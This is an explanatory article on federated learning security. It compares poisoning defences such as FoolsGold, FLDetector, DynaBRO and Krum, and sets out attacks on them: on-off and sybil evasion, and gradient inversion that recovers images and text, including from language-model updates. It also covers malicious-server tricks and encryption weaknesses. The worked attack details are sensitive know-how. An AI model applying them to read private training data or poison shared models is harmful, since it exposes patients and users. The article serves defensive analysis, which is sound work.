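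Momentum does not remove an attacker's vector, so the server still needs a robust rule. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that, with a suitable rule, the remaining gradient goes to zero as training continues, despite the attackers. For centred clipping, the proof holds when up to 10% of endpoints are malicious. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 images, five of the 25 endpoints were malicious, or 11 for one of the attacks. Momentum generally improved every rule they tried. Under the A Little Is Enough attack, centred clipping with momentum was almost as accurate as training without attackers.

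The choice of rule matters even when there are no attackers. Karimireddy and colleagues tested this on MNIST by making each digit half as common as the one before. The median-based rules got stuck at about 75% accuracy because they learned only the two most common digits, a problem centred clipping did not have.

Momentum removes the need for a record on the server, but it does little for privacy by itself. The server must still know how far a vector lies from the previous round's total to clip it. A server that keeps two consecutive messages from an endpoint can recover the latest gradient exactly, because $g_i^t = (m_i^t - \beta m_i^{t-1})/(1-\beta)$. Karimireddy and colleagues say that centred clipping is compatible with secure aggregation, which lets the server see only a sum. An endpoint could clip its own vector before sending it if the server published the previous total. But a malicious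 endpoint could skip that step, so the system would need a way to check that each vector had been clipped.

### Earning trust and spending it

Records help only if past behaviour predicts future behaviour, but an attacker can choose when to misbehave. Sheikhi and colleagues warn that an attacker might behave well to gain trust and attack later. In an on-off attack, an endpoint alternates between honest and harmful behaviour.

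FoolsGold, which penalises endpoints whose accumulated updates point the same way, can be vulnerable to this. Suppose two sybils behave honestly for 90 rounds, sending updates of length 1 that are at right angles to each other. Both then switch to the same poisoned update, also of length 1 and at right angles to everything they sent before. After $k$ rounds of the attack, the cosine between their records is

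$$c = \frac{k^2}{90^2 + k^2}$$

After ten rounds the cosine is only 0.012. By FoolsGold's formula, the sybils keep their full weight for 70 rounds and lose all influence only after about 115. If FoolsGold compared only the current updates, it would find a cosine of 1 between the two poisoned ones and cut off both sybils in the first round of the attack. Real updates are less regular, but a history of honest updates still weakens the evidence of an attack.

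Reputation scores have a similar weakness. In FLARE, the system by Younesi and colleagues, three good rounds make up for one suspicious round. Under that rule alone, an endpoint could attack in every fourth round without lowering its score in the long run.

A shorter memory exposes a change of behaviour sooner but also lets attackers recover their reputation sooner. If a reputation keeps 90% of its old value in each round, an endpoint with a score of 0 needs ten normal rounds to reach 0.65. If it keeps only half, two normal rounds bring the score to 0.75. *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks*, a 2025 paper on learned defences, treats trustworthiness as a hidden quantity that the server estimates from incomplete evidence and revises each round.

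*Attacks against Federated Learning Defense Systems and their Mitigation* (Lewis, Varadharajan and Noman, 2023) studies on-off attacks on defences that scale updates according to how anomalous an endpoint's behaviour is. The endpoint alternates between honest training and an attack, which is either flipping labels or free riding (taking the shared model without doing real training). The paper reports that both versions deceived some well-known defences.

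They also describe attacks that use the defence against other participants. Bad-mouthing reduces a victim's influence on the model, and good-mouthing increases it. Bad-mouthing could work against FoolsGold's formula. If a sybil's record points in the same direction as a hospital's, their cosine is 1 and both lose all their weight, so the attacker loses one false identity but removes the hospital's influence. The attacker would need similar data or the hospital's own updates, which an interceptor could supply. Good-mouthing could work where a server scores models by their distance from the geometric median, because sybils could send models close to the victim's and pull the median towards it. Sheikhi and colleagues note that attackers could vote each other up in systems where endpoints grade one another.

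Lewis and colleagues propose Viceroy, a federated training algorithm, to counter these attacks. They report that it mitigated all of them in their experiments, and they prove that it converges and tolerates adversaries.

Fung and colleagues also discuss intelligent attacks on FoolsGold and suggest directions for further protection. An attacker knows everything its sybils have sent, so it can calculate their similarity in advance and pause any sybil that begins to look suspicious. It can also keep each sybil's disguise the same from round to round. In the earlier two-parameter example, sybils B and C gave themselves away by swapping disguises between rounds, which made the disguises cancel in their records. If B had sent (2, 1) every time and C had sent (−2, 1), their cosine would have stayed at −0.6. The server would have kept penalising B and the honest endpoint, A, and left C to steer the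 model alone. C's disguise would also have pushed the first parameter off course. The attacker could avoid that damage by hiding the disguise in parameters that hardly matter, but FoolsGold's filter for indicative features is meant to ignore those.

### Attackers who change identity

Even a perfect record doesn't help if the attackers change in every round. The unusual gradients in the infiltrated group would then come from everyone in turn, as in the honest group. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that their lower bound would apply to every algorithm in that case, with or without memory. They suggest registering all participants in advance. Registration stops an attacker from creating new identities, but not from compromising different real devices at different times.

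Dorfman and colleagues ask how many such changes a defence can survive. A long history makes changes harder to handle, because each one affects every later calculation that uses data from before it. For example, an endpoint that has recovered from a fault may still look malicious. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a 10,000-round run with momentum relies on about 100 rounds of history. SafeguardSGD, an earlier method, uses windows of about 316 rounds and can handle changes only between windows.

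Their own method, DynaBRO, needs a window that grows only with $\log T$. In each round, it picks a random number $J$, which is 1 half the time, 2 a quarter of the time and so on. Honest endpoints compute gradients on batches of 1, $2^{J-1}$ and $2^J$ examples. The server applies a robust rule to each set and combines the three results, $g^0$, $g^{J-1}$ and $g^J$:

$$g = g^0 + 2^J\,(g^J - g^{J-1})$$

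DynaBRO leaves out the second term if $2^J$ exceeds $T$. Large batches are rare, but the factor $2^J$ exactly offsets their rarity, so on average the differences add up to the result of a batch of about $T$ examples. The average computation per round grows only with $\log T$. DynaBRO also includes a safety filter, because a change of attackers mid-calculation could produce a large error.

With DynaBRO, training converges almost as fast as it would with fixed attackers if the attackers change in no more than about $\sqrt{T}$ of the $T$ training rounds. In a run of 10,000 rounds, that is on the order of 100 changes. Beyond that, performance worsens in proportion to the number of changes. The proof assumes that all endpoints draw from the same data and that the noise has a hard limit. DynaBRO needs no long-term record of each endpoint, but its robust rule still has to compare individual vectors.

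### Poisoning that stays consistent

FLDetector predicts each endpoint's next update from its last one and flags endpoints whose updates repeatedly deviate from the prediction. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) shows how an attacker can evade this check by making its updates more consistent from round to round.

They first found that older attacks partly undo their own effect. They trained a model on MNIST with one fake endpoint for every five genuine ones, using a rule that drops the most extreme values of each parameter. During roughly the first 1,000 rounds of one older attack, about 10% of the parameters in the poisoned updates reversed direction from one round to the next, and the model's error rate was high. Later, more than 40% reversed, so the poisoned updates cancelled each other out and the model recovered.

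The PoisonedFL attack chooses a random direction at the start and pushes the model that way in every round. It adjusts the size of the push according to whether earlier pushes seem to have worked. The attacker does not need to know the defence or see any genuine updates, because the server sends the shared model to every endpoint, including the fake ones. In tests on five datasets, PoisonedFL broke eight defences and often reduced the model to random guessing. FLDetector was ineffective because the malicious updates were consistent from round to round.

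Xie and colleagues then built a defence that looks for updates whose parameters keep pointing the same way, since honest updates may be less consistent. But the attacker could evade it by randomly flipping a small share of the directions each round, which did little to weaken the attack.

### Endpoints that rarely return

A record also needs enough entries to be useful. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for backdoor attacks and defences, includes tasks with very different numbers of endpoints. If the server picks endpoints at random, the benchmark's figures imply the following.

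| Task | Endpoints | Picked per round | Average gap between appearances | Average appearances in 300 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | 100 | 10 | 10 rounds | 30 |
| Handwriting, split by writer | 3,550 | 30 | 118 rounds | 2.5 |
| Reddit next-word prediction | 83,293 | 100 | 833 rounds | 0.36 |
| Sentiment of social media posts | 660,120 | 50 | 13,202 rounds | 0.02 |

In the Reddit task, most endpoints would not appear even once in 300 rounds. FoolsGold's record of an endpoint that has appeared once contains only the current update, so it adds nothing to a comparison within the round. Momentum is also hard to build up, because an endpoint that averages its last ten gradients would need about 8,300 rounds to collect them.

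In the extreme case, each endpoint appears only once and the theorem's problem returns in full. With only one gradient from each endpoint, the server can no longer tell whether 4% of them drew unusual batches or 4% are attackers.

If a system removes identities and shuffles the updates, the server's calculation is permutation-invariant, so the result cannot depend on which endpoint sent which update, whatever the server stores and however often endpoints return. The 2025 paper on learned defences notes that cryptographic identity schemes offer stronger protection against attackers who disconnect and rejoin. But these schemes tie each endpoint to a lasting identity, which anonymous systems try to avoid. Records therefore suit small, stable groups such as hospital consortia, but each participant in such a group also sends a long series of updates that an interceptor could collect.

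### How history-based defences now compare

Developers' own tests tend to favour records. Younesi and colleagues, for instance, report that FLARE improves robustness by up to 16%. But Khan and colleagues warn that subtle flaws in how researchers test defences can create a false sense of security, so comparisons by other researchers matter more.

Dao and colleagues tested defences on CIFAR-10 with 100 endpoints, ten of them malicious. The server picked ten endpoints at random each round. The 300-round attack began after the model had converged. The table gives the attack's average success rate over the last 30 rounds of the attack, so lower is better for the defender. The edge-case attack uses rare inputs as its trigger, while A3FL and IBA optimise the trigger to suit the model.

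| Defence | Designed to keep records | Fixed pattern | Distributed pattern | Edge-case | A3FL | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | No | 58.2% | 37.8% | 46.6% | 96.9% | 100% |
| FoolsGold | Yes | 86.5% | 22.6% | 14.5% | 100% | 100% |
| FLDetector | Yes | 51.9% | 30.4% | 41.9% | 93.5% | 100% |
| Median | No | 59.5% | 16.2% | 50.7% | 98.9% | 100% |
| Krum | No | 5.1% | 1.8% | 32.5% | 31.9% | 100% |
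| Multi-Krum | No | 12.2% | 3.4% | 35.4% | 60.5% | 100% |
| Robust learning rate | No | 11.3% | 23.4% | 2.8% | 64.5% | 60.8% |

Krum did better than both history-based defences against three of the five attacks, but FoolsGold did better than Krum against the edge-case attack. No defence reliably stopped IBA. Some of the memoryless defences look better in these results than they are. Dao and colleagues told Multi-Krum how many updates were malicious in each round. The robust learning rate, which reverses the direction of updates it treats as malicious, let every attack reach 100% success at some point before the final rounds.

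FoolsGold did worse than no defence against the fixed pattern. A likely reason is that it looks for multiple attackers sending similar updates, and with this random selection about three-quarters of rounds would contain at most one attacker. The attackers also trained on different data, which made their updates less alike. The gap was wider on the handwriting task, where the same attack succeeded 98.3% of the time against FoolsGold, 65.2% against a plain average and 0.2% against Krum. When all the attackers sent enlarged updates in a single round, the backdoor succeeded every time against FoolsGold on both datasets. A rule that discards extreme values kept the success rate below 1%.

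FLDetector caught only 20% of malicious updates, and 60% of the updates it flagged were honest. Both figures were the same for all five attacks, which suggests that its decisions hardly depended on what the attackers did. In this test, each endpoint took part in about one round in ten, whereas Zhang, Cao and colleagues tested FLDetector with every endpoint in every round.

These comparisons cover whole defences, so they do not isolate the effect of the record, but they show that a defence with records can perform worse than a simple rule without them.

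Memoryless rules are not safe either. In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed attacks for an opponent who knows the defence and can read every honest update before sending its own. With 20 endpoints training on CIFAR-10, Krum selected a single attacker's update in every round, and two attackers were enough to plant a backdoor despite a median-based rule. The attacker used the honest updates to work out how close its own had to be for Krum to select it, so the ability to intercept and read updates could make this attack practical.

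Fenaux and colleagues had more success when they combined Krum with retraining on 2,000 clean images, 4% of the total, after federated training ended. With eight attackers, the success rate of one backdoor fell from almost 100% to 36%, and accuracy on normal images fell from 79.9% to 76.0%. They count any rate below 50% as a successful defence, although the trigger still worked on more than a third of images. This defence needs no record of any endpoint, but the server still has to inspect every update to run Krum, and it needs clean data of its own.

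## What an interceptor can learn from updates and records

An update can reveal anything from the rough mix of an endpoint's data to an exact copy of it. How much it reveals depends mainly on how many examples went into it, how many training steps it covers and how the model is built. The leak is worst in the simplest case, where the model has one layer and the update comes from a single example.

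### Reading one example out of a gradient

Most classifiers end in a softmax layer, which turns its input $x$ into a probability for each class. The layer has a row of weights and a bias for every class. For a single example and the usual error measure, cross-entropy, the gradients are

$$\nabla_b = p - y, \qquad \nabla_W = (p-y)\,x^\top$$

Here $p$ lists the predicted probabilities, and $y$ has a 1 for the true class and a 0 for every other class. Each row of the weight gradient is therefore the input multiplied by one entry of the bias gradient.

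Suppose the input is (0.2, 0.9), the model predicts $p = (0.7, 0.3)$ and the true class is 2, so $y = (0, 1)$. The endpoint sends

$$\nabla_b = (0.7,\ -0.7), \qquad \nabla_W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.14 & 0.63 \\ -0.14 & -0.63 \end{pmatrix}$$

An interceptor who has only these six numbers can recover the example. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so only the true class can have a negative bias entry, which means the label is 2. Dividing the first row of weights by its bias entry gives (0.14/0.7, 0.63/0.7) = (0.2, 0.9), the original input. If the endpoint instead sends the change in its model after one step, the learning rate cancels in the division, so the method still works.

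The digit classifier in the FoolsGold tests is a single softmax layer with 7,840 weights, 784 for each of ten digits, and no bias to divide by. The lack of a bias protects very little, because each row of an update computed from one image is that image multiplied by some number, apart from a regularisation term that the server can calculate and subtract. The picture appears with the wrong brightness, and the one row whose sign differs from the other nine gives the label. In the only test that showed a benefit from FoolsGold's history, every endpoint computed each update from a single image, so the server could have recovered the images directly from the updates.

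Larger batches blur the result. The same division then returns a mixture of the inputs, $\sum_i \lambda_i x_i$, with

$$\lambda_i = \frac{p_{ik} - y_{ik}}{\sum_j (p_{jk} - y_{jk})}$$

for class $k$. These coefficients add up to 1, but some may be negative, in which case the mixture can look like nothing in particular. If an endpoint holds only one digit, though, all of them are positive and the mixture is a blurred average of its images. A batch of 50 ones would hide each person's handwriting but not the fact that they were all ones.

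### Recovering whole batches of images

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) use the same division on networks with more than one layer in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*. Their attack needs a first layer that is fully connected, so that every neuron receives every pixel, and that uses the ReLU function, which outputs zero when a neuron's total input is negative. An image for which a neuron outputs zero adds nothing to that neuron's gradient. If only one image in the batch activates a neuron, the neuron's gradient comes from that image alone, and the division recovers the image exactly.

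Earlier attacks of this kind stopped there, but the new one subtracts the images it has found from the gradient and uses what remains to recover more. Suppose one neuron responds to image A, a second to A and B, and a third to A, B and C. The attacker recovers A from the first neuron, then calculates A's contribution to the gradient and removes it, which leaves only B in the second neuron. Removing B's contribution as well leaves only C in the third.

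To calculate a candidate image's contribution, the attacker needs the image's label, so it tries every label and keeps the one that reproduces the observed bias gradient. If no label fits, the candidate was a mixture and the attacker discards it. The attacker can therefore confirm each recovery without seeing the real data.

The table gives the share of each batch that a passive server recovered on average. HARUS is a set of movement readings from smartphones.

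| Data | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-10 images | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
| HARUS readings | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| MNIST digits | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

These are exact copies, but the conditions favour the attacker. The two-layer network had 1,000 neurons in its first layer and random starting weights, and each endpoint sent a single gradient. Most image models begin with convolutional layers. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave these and FedAvg to future work.

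The attack also exposes some people more than others. It begins with neurons that few images activate, so it recovers unusual images first, such as very dark photographs, and may never recover typical ones. In a hospital's data, the patients most at risk would probably be those who least resemble the others.

### Guessing the data and checking the gradient

When no formula returns the data, an attacker can search for it. In gradient inversion by optimisation, the attacker starts with random data, runs it through the shared model and compares the resulting gradient with the intercepted one. It then adjusts the data to bring the two closer and repeats. Wang, Hugh and Li (2024), in *More Than Enough Is Too Much*, write the goal as

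$$(x', y')^{*} = \arg\min_{x',\,y'} D\big(\nabla L(x', y'),\ g\big)$$

where $g$ is the intercepted gradient and $D$ is a measure of distance, such as the squared difference or one minus the cosine similarity. This is ordinary training turned around: the model stays fixed and the data changes.

Many inputs can produce similar gradients, so attackers add assumptions about what real data looks like. Early attacks penalised noisy images. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes a later shift to generative models, which restrict the search to realistic pictures. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) uses a pre-trained image generator to attack vision transformers that endpoints fine-tune with LoRA, a method that trains only small added matrices. It shows reconstructions from batches of 4 and 16 after a single step.

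*ARES* (2026) explains that passive searches tend to work well only on small batches of fairly simple data, because the contributions of different examples become entangled as a batch grows. An attacker doesn't need to know the exact batch size, however. In *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, Bouros and Liavas (2026) found that moderately overestimating it generally preserved or even improved the reconstructions.

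The attacker also needs the model. *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026) assumes an adversary who intercepts traffic between endpoint and server and knows every parameter. Learning the parameters is easier than intercepting the traffic, since anyone who enrols as an endpoint receives the model.

### Recovering text

Text is harder to recover by search than images, because pixel values can be slightly wrong and still look right, while words must come from a fixed set. However, a language model's gradient can reveal which words the training text contained. The model stores a row of numbers for each token, which is a word or part of a word. If it keeps separate tables for reading and writing tokens, only the tokens in the training text get a non-zero gradient in the reading table. An interceptor can therefore identify the tokens used from the non-zero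 rows, much as in the word-count models that McMahan and colleagues warned about.

In *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026) turn such a list back into sentences. Their program extends partial sentences one token at a time, preferring continuations that fit the gradient and read fluently. It then calculates the gradient each finished sentence would have produced and accepts the sentence only if several of its tokens match the observed gradient at the same scale. As in the image attack, it subtracts what it has found from the gradient and searches again. In one test, the first pass found 51 sentences and later passes found another 49.

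That test used Pythia-160M, a small pre-trained language model, and 128 film-review extracts of up to 16 tokens each. The attack recovered 100 of the extracts word for word and produced no false ones. The attacker was another endpoint that could see only the average of the updates from four others, each with 32 sentences. For a single training step, that average is the same as one endpoint's gradient on all 128 sentences. A server that reads the four updates separately has an easier task, because each covers only 32 sentences. On groups of 32 very short sentences, the attack recovered more than 90% of the sentences and took about a minute or less on one graphics processor.

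Sequence length was a greater obstacle. On a collection of company emails, recovery stayed at 100% up to 48 tokens per sequence but dropped sharply at 96, where a third of the sentences the attack accepted were wrong. The attack also works best on one family of model designs. Against GPT-2, which is built differently and uses the same table for reading and writing tokens, a reduced version of the attack produced 57 sentences across all the tests, 38 of them correct.

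Shrikanth and colleagues report that three older attacks recovered no sentence exactly in any of their tests. This slightly overstates the gap, since at least one of those attacks cannot recover a sequence's final token, so a sentence that is otherwise perfect still counts as a failure. One of the three is *SOMP* (2026), which assumes an honest-but-curious server and reports better reconstructions than earlier text attacks, especially with long sequences and large batches.

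Fine-tuning only a few parameters does not in itself protect users' data. *MineGrad* (2026) reconstructed text from the LoRA gradients of 100 users fine-tuning BERT, another language model, with overlap scores at or near the maximum. Reconstruction was less accurate for longer sequences and more accurate with larger LoRA matrices.

### Answering a narrower question

An interceptor may be able to learn about the training data without reconstructing it. *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reconstruction from two kinds of inference. Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in the training data. Property inference tests whether the data has some general feature, such as a high share of patients with one disease.

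To test whether a record was in the training data, the attacker must already have that record. It can calculate the gradient that the record would produce and look for traces of it in the update, usually with a classifier trained to spot the difference. A more active attacker can alter the shared model so that it performs badly on the record. If an endpoint holds the record, its next round of training will reduce that error. Membership can be sensitive even though the attacker learns nothing new about the record's contents, because being in a cancer clinic's data implies a diagnosis.

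To infer a property of the training data, the attacker builds some datasets that have it and some that do not, runs them through the shared model and checks which gradients the intercepted one resembles. Sometimes simple arithmetic is enough to recover the number of examples in each class. If an untrained softmax layer with ten classes gives each a probability of 0.1, the gradient's bias entry for class $c$ in a batch of 50 is $0.1 - n_c/50$, where $n_c$ is the number of examples in that class. An entry of −0.3 means that exactly 20 of the 50 examples belong to it. If the classes are diagnoses, the interceptor learns how many patients have each disease, even when the batch is larger.

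### How realistic training weakens the attacks

The alarming results on images mostly come from untrained models and single gradients, which Wang and colleagues argue production systems don't expose. When they repeated a well-known optimisation attack on single CIFAR-10 images, the reconstructions were noisy for an untrained network with ordinary starting weights and hardly recognisable for a pre-trained one. The original attack code had set the starting weights over an unusually wide range, which makes gradients more informative. Even then, the attack's success depended on lucky random starting data.

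Local training adds a second obstacle, because an interceptor can't see the intermediate models in FedAvg. Dividing the total change by the learning rate gives a rough estimate of a gradient, but Wang and colleagues found it far from accurate when training makes several passes through the data. They also found that some attacks on deeper networks succeeded because the victim's model had been switched out of training mode, which a real endpoint would have no reason to do.

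Much of this evidence concerns older attacks on images and carries over poorly to text. The Pythia models in the 2026 attack were pre-trained, and the list of words in the gradient does not depend on how good the model is. Shrikanth and colleagues also tried 20 combinations of learning rate and number of local steps and recovered just as much in each. Small steps could explain this, because if the model barely moves during local training, the total change is close to a multiple of one gradient. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025) had already argued that researchers were underestimating the danger to language models.

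Clipping the gradients had no effect on the text attack, but adding random noise prevented exact recovery at every level tested. An adaptive optimiser on the server also prevented exact recovery by distorting the relative sizes of the parameters' changes. It would not hinder an interceptor inside the server, who reads the updates before they reach the optimiser.

The risk from interception varies widely. A hospital that takes hundreds of local steps on a well-trained image model gives a passive interceptor little chance of recovering a scan with the methods tested so far. An organisation that fine-tunes a language model on short messages, with small steps and no added noise, should assume that someone who reads its updates can recover some of the messages.

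### Servers that alter the model

The attacks described so far need only a passive interceptor, but a malicious server can recover far more. In tests by Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, a server used a sample of similar data to adjust only the first layer's biases, which raised recovery of 256-image CIFAR-10 batches from 21.5% to 99.9%.

Such changes leave traces that an endpoint can look for. *Hear No Evil* (Wang and Li, 2025) reviews the known attacks for these traces. The crudest attacks insert a fully connected layer at the front of the network, where it receives the raw input. Common machine-learning software compares the parameters it receives with the model it expects, so it either reports an error or ignores the extra layer. Other attacks keep the architecture but set the convolutional filters to pass images through unchanged. An endpoint can detect this by checking whether one entry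 in each filter is far larger than the rest.

A third approach makes one example dominate the batch. To detect it, the endpoint can divide the size of the largest per-example gradient by the sum of the sizes of the others, for each layer. A ratio above 1 is suspicious. Four gradients of equal size give a ratio of 1/3, while sizes of 9, 1, 1 and 1 give 3. But Wang and Li found that this test missed attacks designed to expose many examples at once, because no single example dominates the batch.

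The hardest attack to spot is SEER, which trains the altered model and a secret decoder together instead of editing parameters by hand. It can extract one image from a batch of 512 while the gradients look normal. SEER selects an image by its rank within the batch, such as the darkest. This depends on batch normalisation, which links the examples in a batch. Many newer models normalise each example separately, which removes the link. Several steps of local training also tend to overwrite the server's changes to the model.

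Wang and Li also propose a general check. Before training begins, the endpoint takes five trial steps on 128 of its own examples and measures how abruptly the important layers change. This took less than a second. The anomaly score stayed below 4,000 throughout training for an ordinary model, but one attack raised it to nearly 100 billion. The detailed results cover only that attack, so they do not fully support the paper's conclusion that malicious servers pose no serious threat in practice. The check also has to run in software that the server's operator does not control, and on a phone the same company often supplies the software and runs the server.

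### What a stored record adds

An interceptor who reads one update can try these attacks once. *The Federation Strikes Back* (Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues, 2025) lists the ability to watch an endpoint's updates over time as one of the server's particular advantages. A state-based defence makes this possible by design, and the record it keeps adds to the risk in three ways.

The first is linkage. A sentence recovered from an anonymous update may reveal little. But if the server labels each update with its endpoint and one sentence recovered from an endpoint contains a name, the other sentences from that endpoint probably belong to that person or their employer. Linkage also makes stronger attacks possible. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi describe earlier attacks in which a malicious server recovers full batches by targeting the same endpoint over several rounds. These attacks don't work on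 phones that appear only once, but the small, stable groups that suit state-based defences take part repeatedly.

Second, a record averages away randomness. The sum FoolsGold uses to detect a shared goal also helps an interceptor infer what data an honest endpoint holds. If the batches vary independently, the steady part of the sum grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the random part grows only with its square root. Over 3,000 rounds, the random part shrinks about 55-fold relative to the steady part.

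In the FoolsGold paper, Fung and colleagues plotted the accumulated last-layer updates of ten honest endpoints and five sybils training a face-recognition model. When each honest endpoint held photographs of a different person, their accumulated updates clearly differed, and an interceptor with the record could have matched each endpoint to a person in the model's list. When every honest endpoint held the same mix of people, their updates differed only by random variation, so an interceptor could have learned much less.

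Third, a stored record also exposes rounds that ended before an intruder broke in. How much it reveals depends on what the server keeps.

| What the server stores for each endpoint | What one theft can reveal | What it tends to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Every update, with the models used | Data from any round in which an attack works | Examples that no attack can separate |
| The latest update, as in FLDetector | Data behind one round | Earlier data, if it has changed |
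| The sum of all updates, as in FoolsGold | Classes held and their typical features | Individual examples and dates |
| One score, as in Hybrid Reputation Aggregation | How unusual the endpoint looks to the server | The data itself |

A full sequence of updates is the most revealing, because the attacker can choose the rounds that leak the most. In the FoolsGold digit tests, an endpoint had about 6,000 images and drew 50 per round for 3,000 rounds, so it used each image about 25 times. An image that is hard to recover from one batch may be easier to recover from another. *A Unified Control Framework* lists leakage that builds up over several rounds as a separate research topic. None of the state-based defences described earlier stores the full sequence, but someone who taps the server for the whole run could collect it. For a model with 11.2 million parameters, 5,000 updates from one hospital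 would take up about 224 gigabytes, which an attacker could feasibly store.

A sum of updates is less useful for reconstruction than a single update. The endpoint computed each update on a different model, so the attacker can't check a guess against the total using any one model. One image among 6,000 also contributes very little to the sum. FoolsGold reduces the exposure further if the server stores only the output layer. In a deep network, that layer's input is internal features rather than pixels, so dividing its weight gradients by its bias gradients gives typical features at best. In a one-layer model, the input is the image itself, so the record for an endpoint that held pictures of one person would contain something like a blurred portrait.

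This protection fails if the intruder stays. The difference between two successive sums is the latest update:

$$R_i^{(t)} - R_i^{(t-1)} = \Delta_{i,t}$$

An attacker who copies FoolsGold's record after every round therefore gets the full sequence of updates from then on, for whichever layers the server stores. FLDetector's record holds a single update, which is a real gradient, so an attacker who has the matching model can test guesses against it. But FLDetector assumes that each endpoint uses all its data at once, which would mean about 500 images each if 100 endpoints shared CIFAR-10. At a similar batch size of 512, the passive image attack recovered only 7% of the CIFAR-10 images.

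An interceptor cannot recover a photograph from a single reputation score, but can still learn something from it. If a reputation keeps 90% of its old value and moves from 0.80 to 0.77, the latest mark was (0.77 − 0.72)/0.1 = 0.5. Under the standard thresholds in Hybrid Reputation Aggregation, that mark means the endpoint's model was at distance 5 from the centre of the group. A persistently low score could point to an attacker or to a clinic with unusual patients. Logs of behaviour can reveal more. FLARE records when endpoints take part and how quickly they respond. Phones usually take part when they are idle and charging, so the log could show roughly when their owners sleep.

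Storing only a score reduces the damage if someone steals the database, but an interceptor inside the running server can still read every full model.

### Endpoints that poison in order to spy

Defences against poisoning can also increase what other endpoints learn. Yue and colleagues studied an endpoint that sends harmful updates to uncover its peers' data. It has no access to their updates and can observe only how the shared model changes between rounds.

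Poisoning can help such an attacker by slowing down training, because a poorly trained model reveals more about its data. It may also cause the server to exclude some endpoints, which leaves fewer contributions mixed together. In the extreme case, Krum, the server uses only one endpoint's update in each round, so every participant can recover that individual update by subtracting one shared model from the next.

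The experiments used ten endpoints, MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST pictures of clothing, with five local steps and batches of 100. The attacker guessed which rule the server might be using, then used a pre-trained image generator to help search for images that would reproduce the change in the shared model. A badly chosen defence improved the reconstructed images by 10% to 15% compared with no defence, even when the attacker only listened. With a listening attacker, Krum also cut the model's accuracy on MNIST from 82.0% to 59.2%, which fits the idea that slower learning leaks more.

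The effect varied. When the attacker reversed the signs of its updates on Fashion-MNIST, taking the median stopped the poisoning and made reconstruction harder. Noise added by the endpoints sometimes helped the attacker in the first 20 rounds, again by slowing training, but hindered it later. The images were small and simple, and none of the four server defences kept a record of each endpoint. FoolsGold could still have a similar effect if it wrongly cut most endpoints' weights to zero, because the shared model would then depend on the few that remained.

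Secure aggregation does not stop this attacker either, as Yue and colleagues point out, because the attack needs only the shared model.

### When every endpoint holds the same key

Encryption can fail to protect updates if the endpoints share a key. In *Towards Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning using Hybrid Homomorphic Encryption*, Costa, Correia and colleagues (2026) found this weakness in earlier systems based on homomorphic encryption, which lets a server calculate with values it cannot read. Homomorphic encryption is slow and produces large files, so an endpoint in these systems encrypts its update with a fast conventional cipher, encrypts only the cipher's small key homomorphically, and sends both.

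All the endpoints have the same homomorphic secret key because each must decrypt the shared model. In the paper's example, a participant called Eve intercepts what another participant, Alice, sends to the server. Eve can use the secret key to decrypt Alice's cipher key, and use that cipher key to decrypt Alice's update. She can then try any of the attacks on readable updates.

Costa and colleagues offer two remedies. In the first, a trusted authority gives Alice and the server a secret mask. Alice masks her cipher key before encrypting it, so Eve would recover only the masked version. The server can remove the mask without decrypting the key. In the second, Alice adds another layer of encryption that only the server can remove, which works much like TLS. In tests with 12 endpoints on MNIST, both remedies kept the model's accuracy. Masking added almost no overhead, and the extra encryption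 added a modest amount of time and traffic.

Both remedies protect Alice from Eve, but not from Eve and the server together. The server can remove the mask or the outer layer, and Eve has the key to decrypt what remains. Costa and colleagues therefore assume that the server never colludes with an endpoint. A curious server could get around that assumption by enrolling its own endpoint, which would receive the same secret key as the others.

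## Why secure aggregation blinds these defences

A server can average updates without reading any of them, because it needs only their sum. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) sets out the protocol that many later versions of secure aggregation build on. Each endpoint adds random numbers to its update, chosen so that they cancel when the server sums the messages. The server gets the correct total, but it can no longer compare an endpoint's update with those of other endpoints, as FoolsGold does, or with the endpoint's own past updates, as FLDetector does.

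### Masks that cancel

In round 1 of the earlier example, the honest endpoint A sent (1, 0), and the sybils B and C sent (2, 1) and (−2, 1). To hide these updates, each pair of endpoints agrees on a random vector called a mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. Suppose the masks are (5, −3) for A and B, (−2, 7) for A and C, and (4, 1) for B and C.

| Endpoint | Update | Masks | Message to the server |
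|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | + (5, −3) + (−2, 7) | (4, 4) |
| B | (2, 1) | − (5, −3) + (4, 1) | (1, 5) |
| C | (−2, 1) | − (−2, 7) − (4, 1) | (−4, −7) |
| Total | (1, 2) | (0, 0) | (1, 2) |

The total is correct, but the server cannot use the individual messages to compare the clients' updates. The cosine between B's and C's messages is −0.95, while the cosine between their updates is −0.6, and different masks would have changed the first value.

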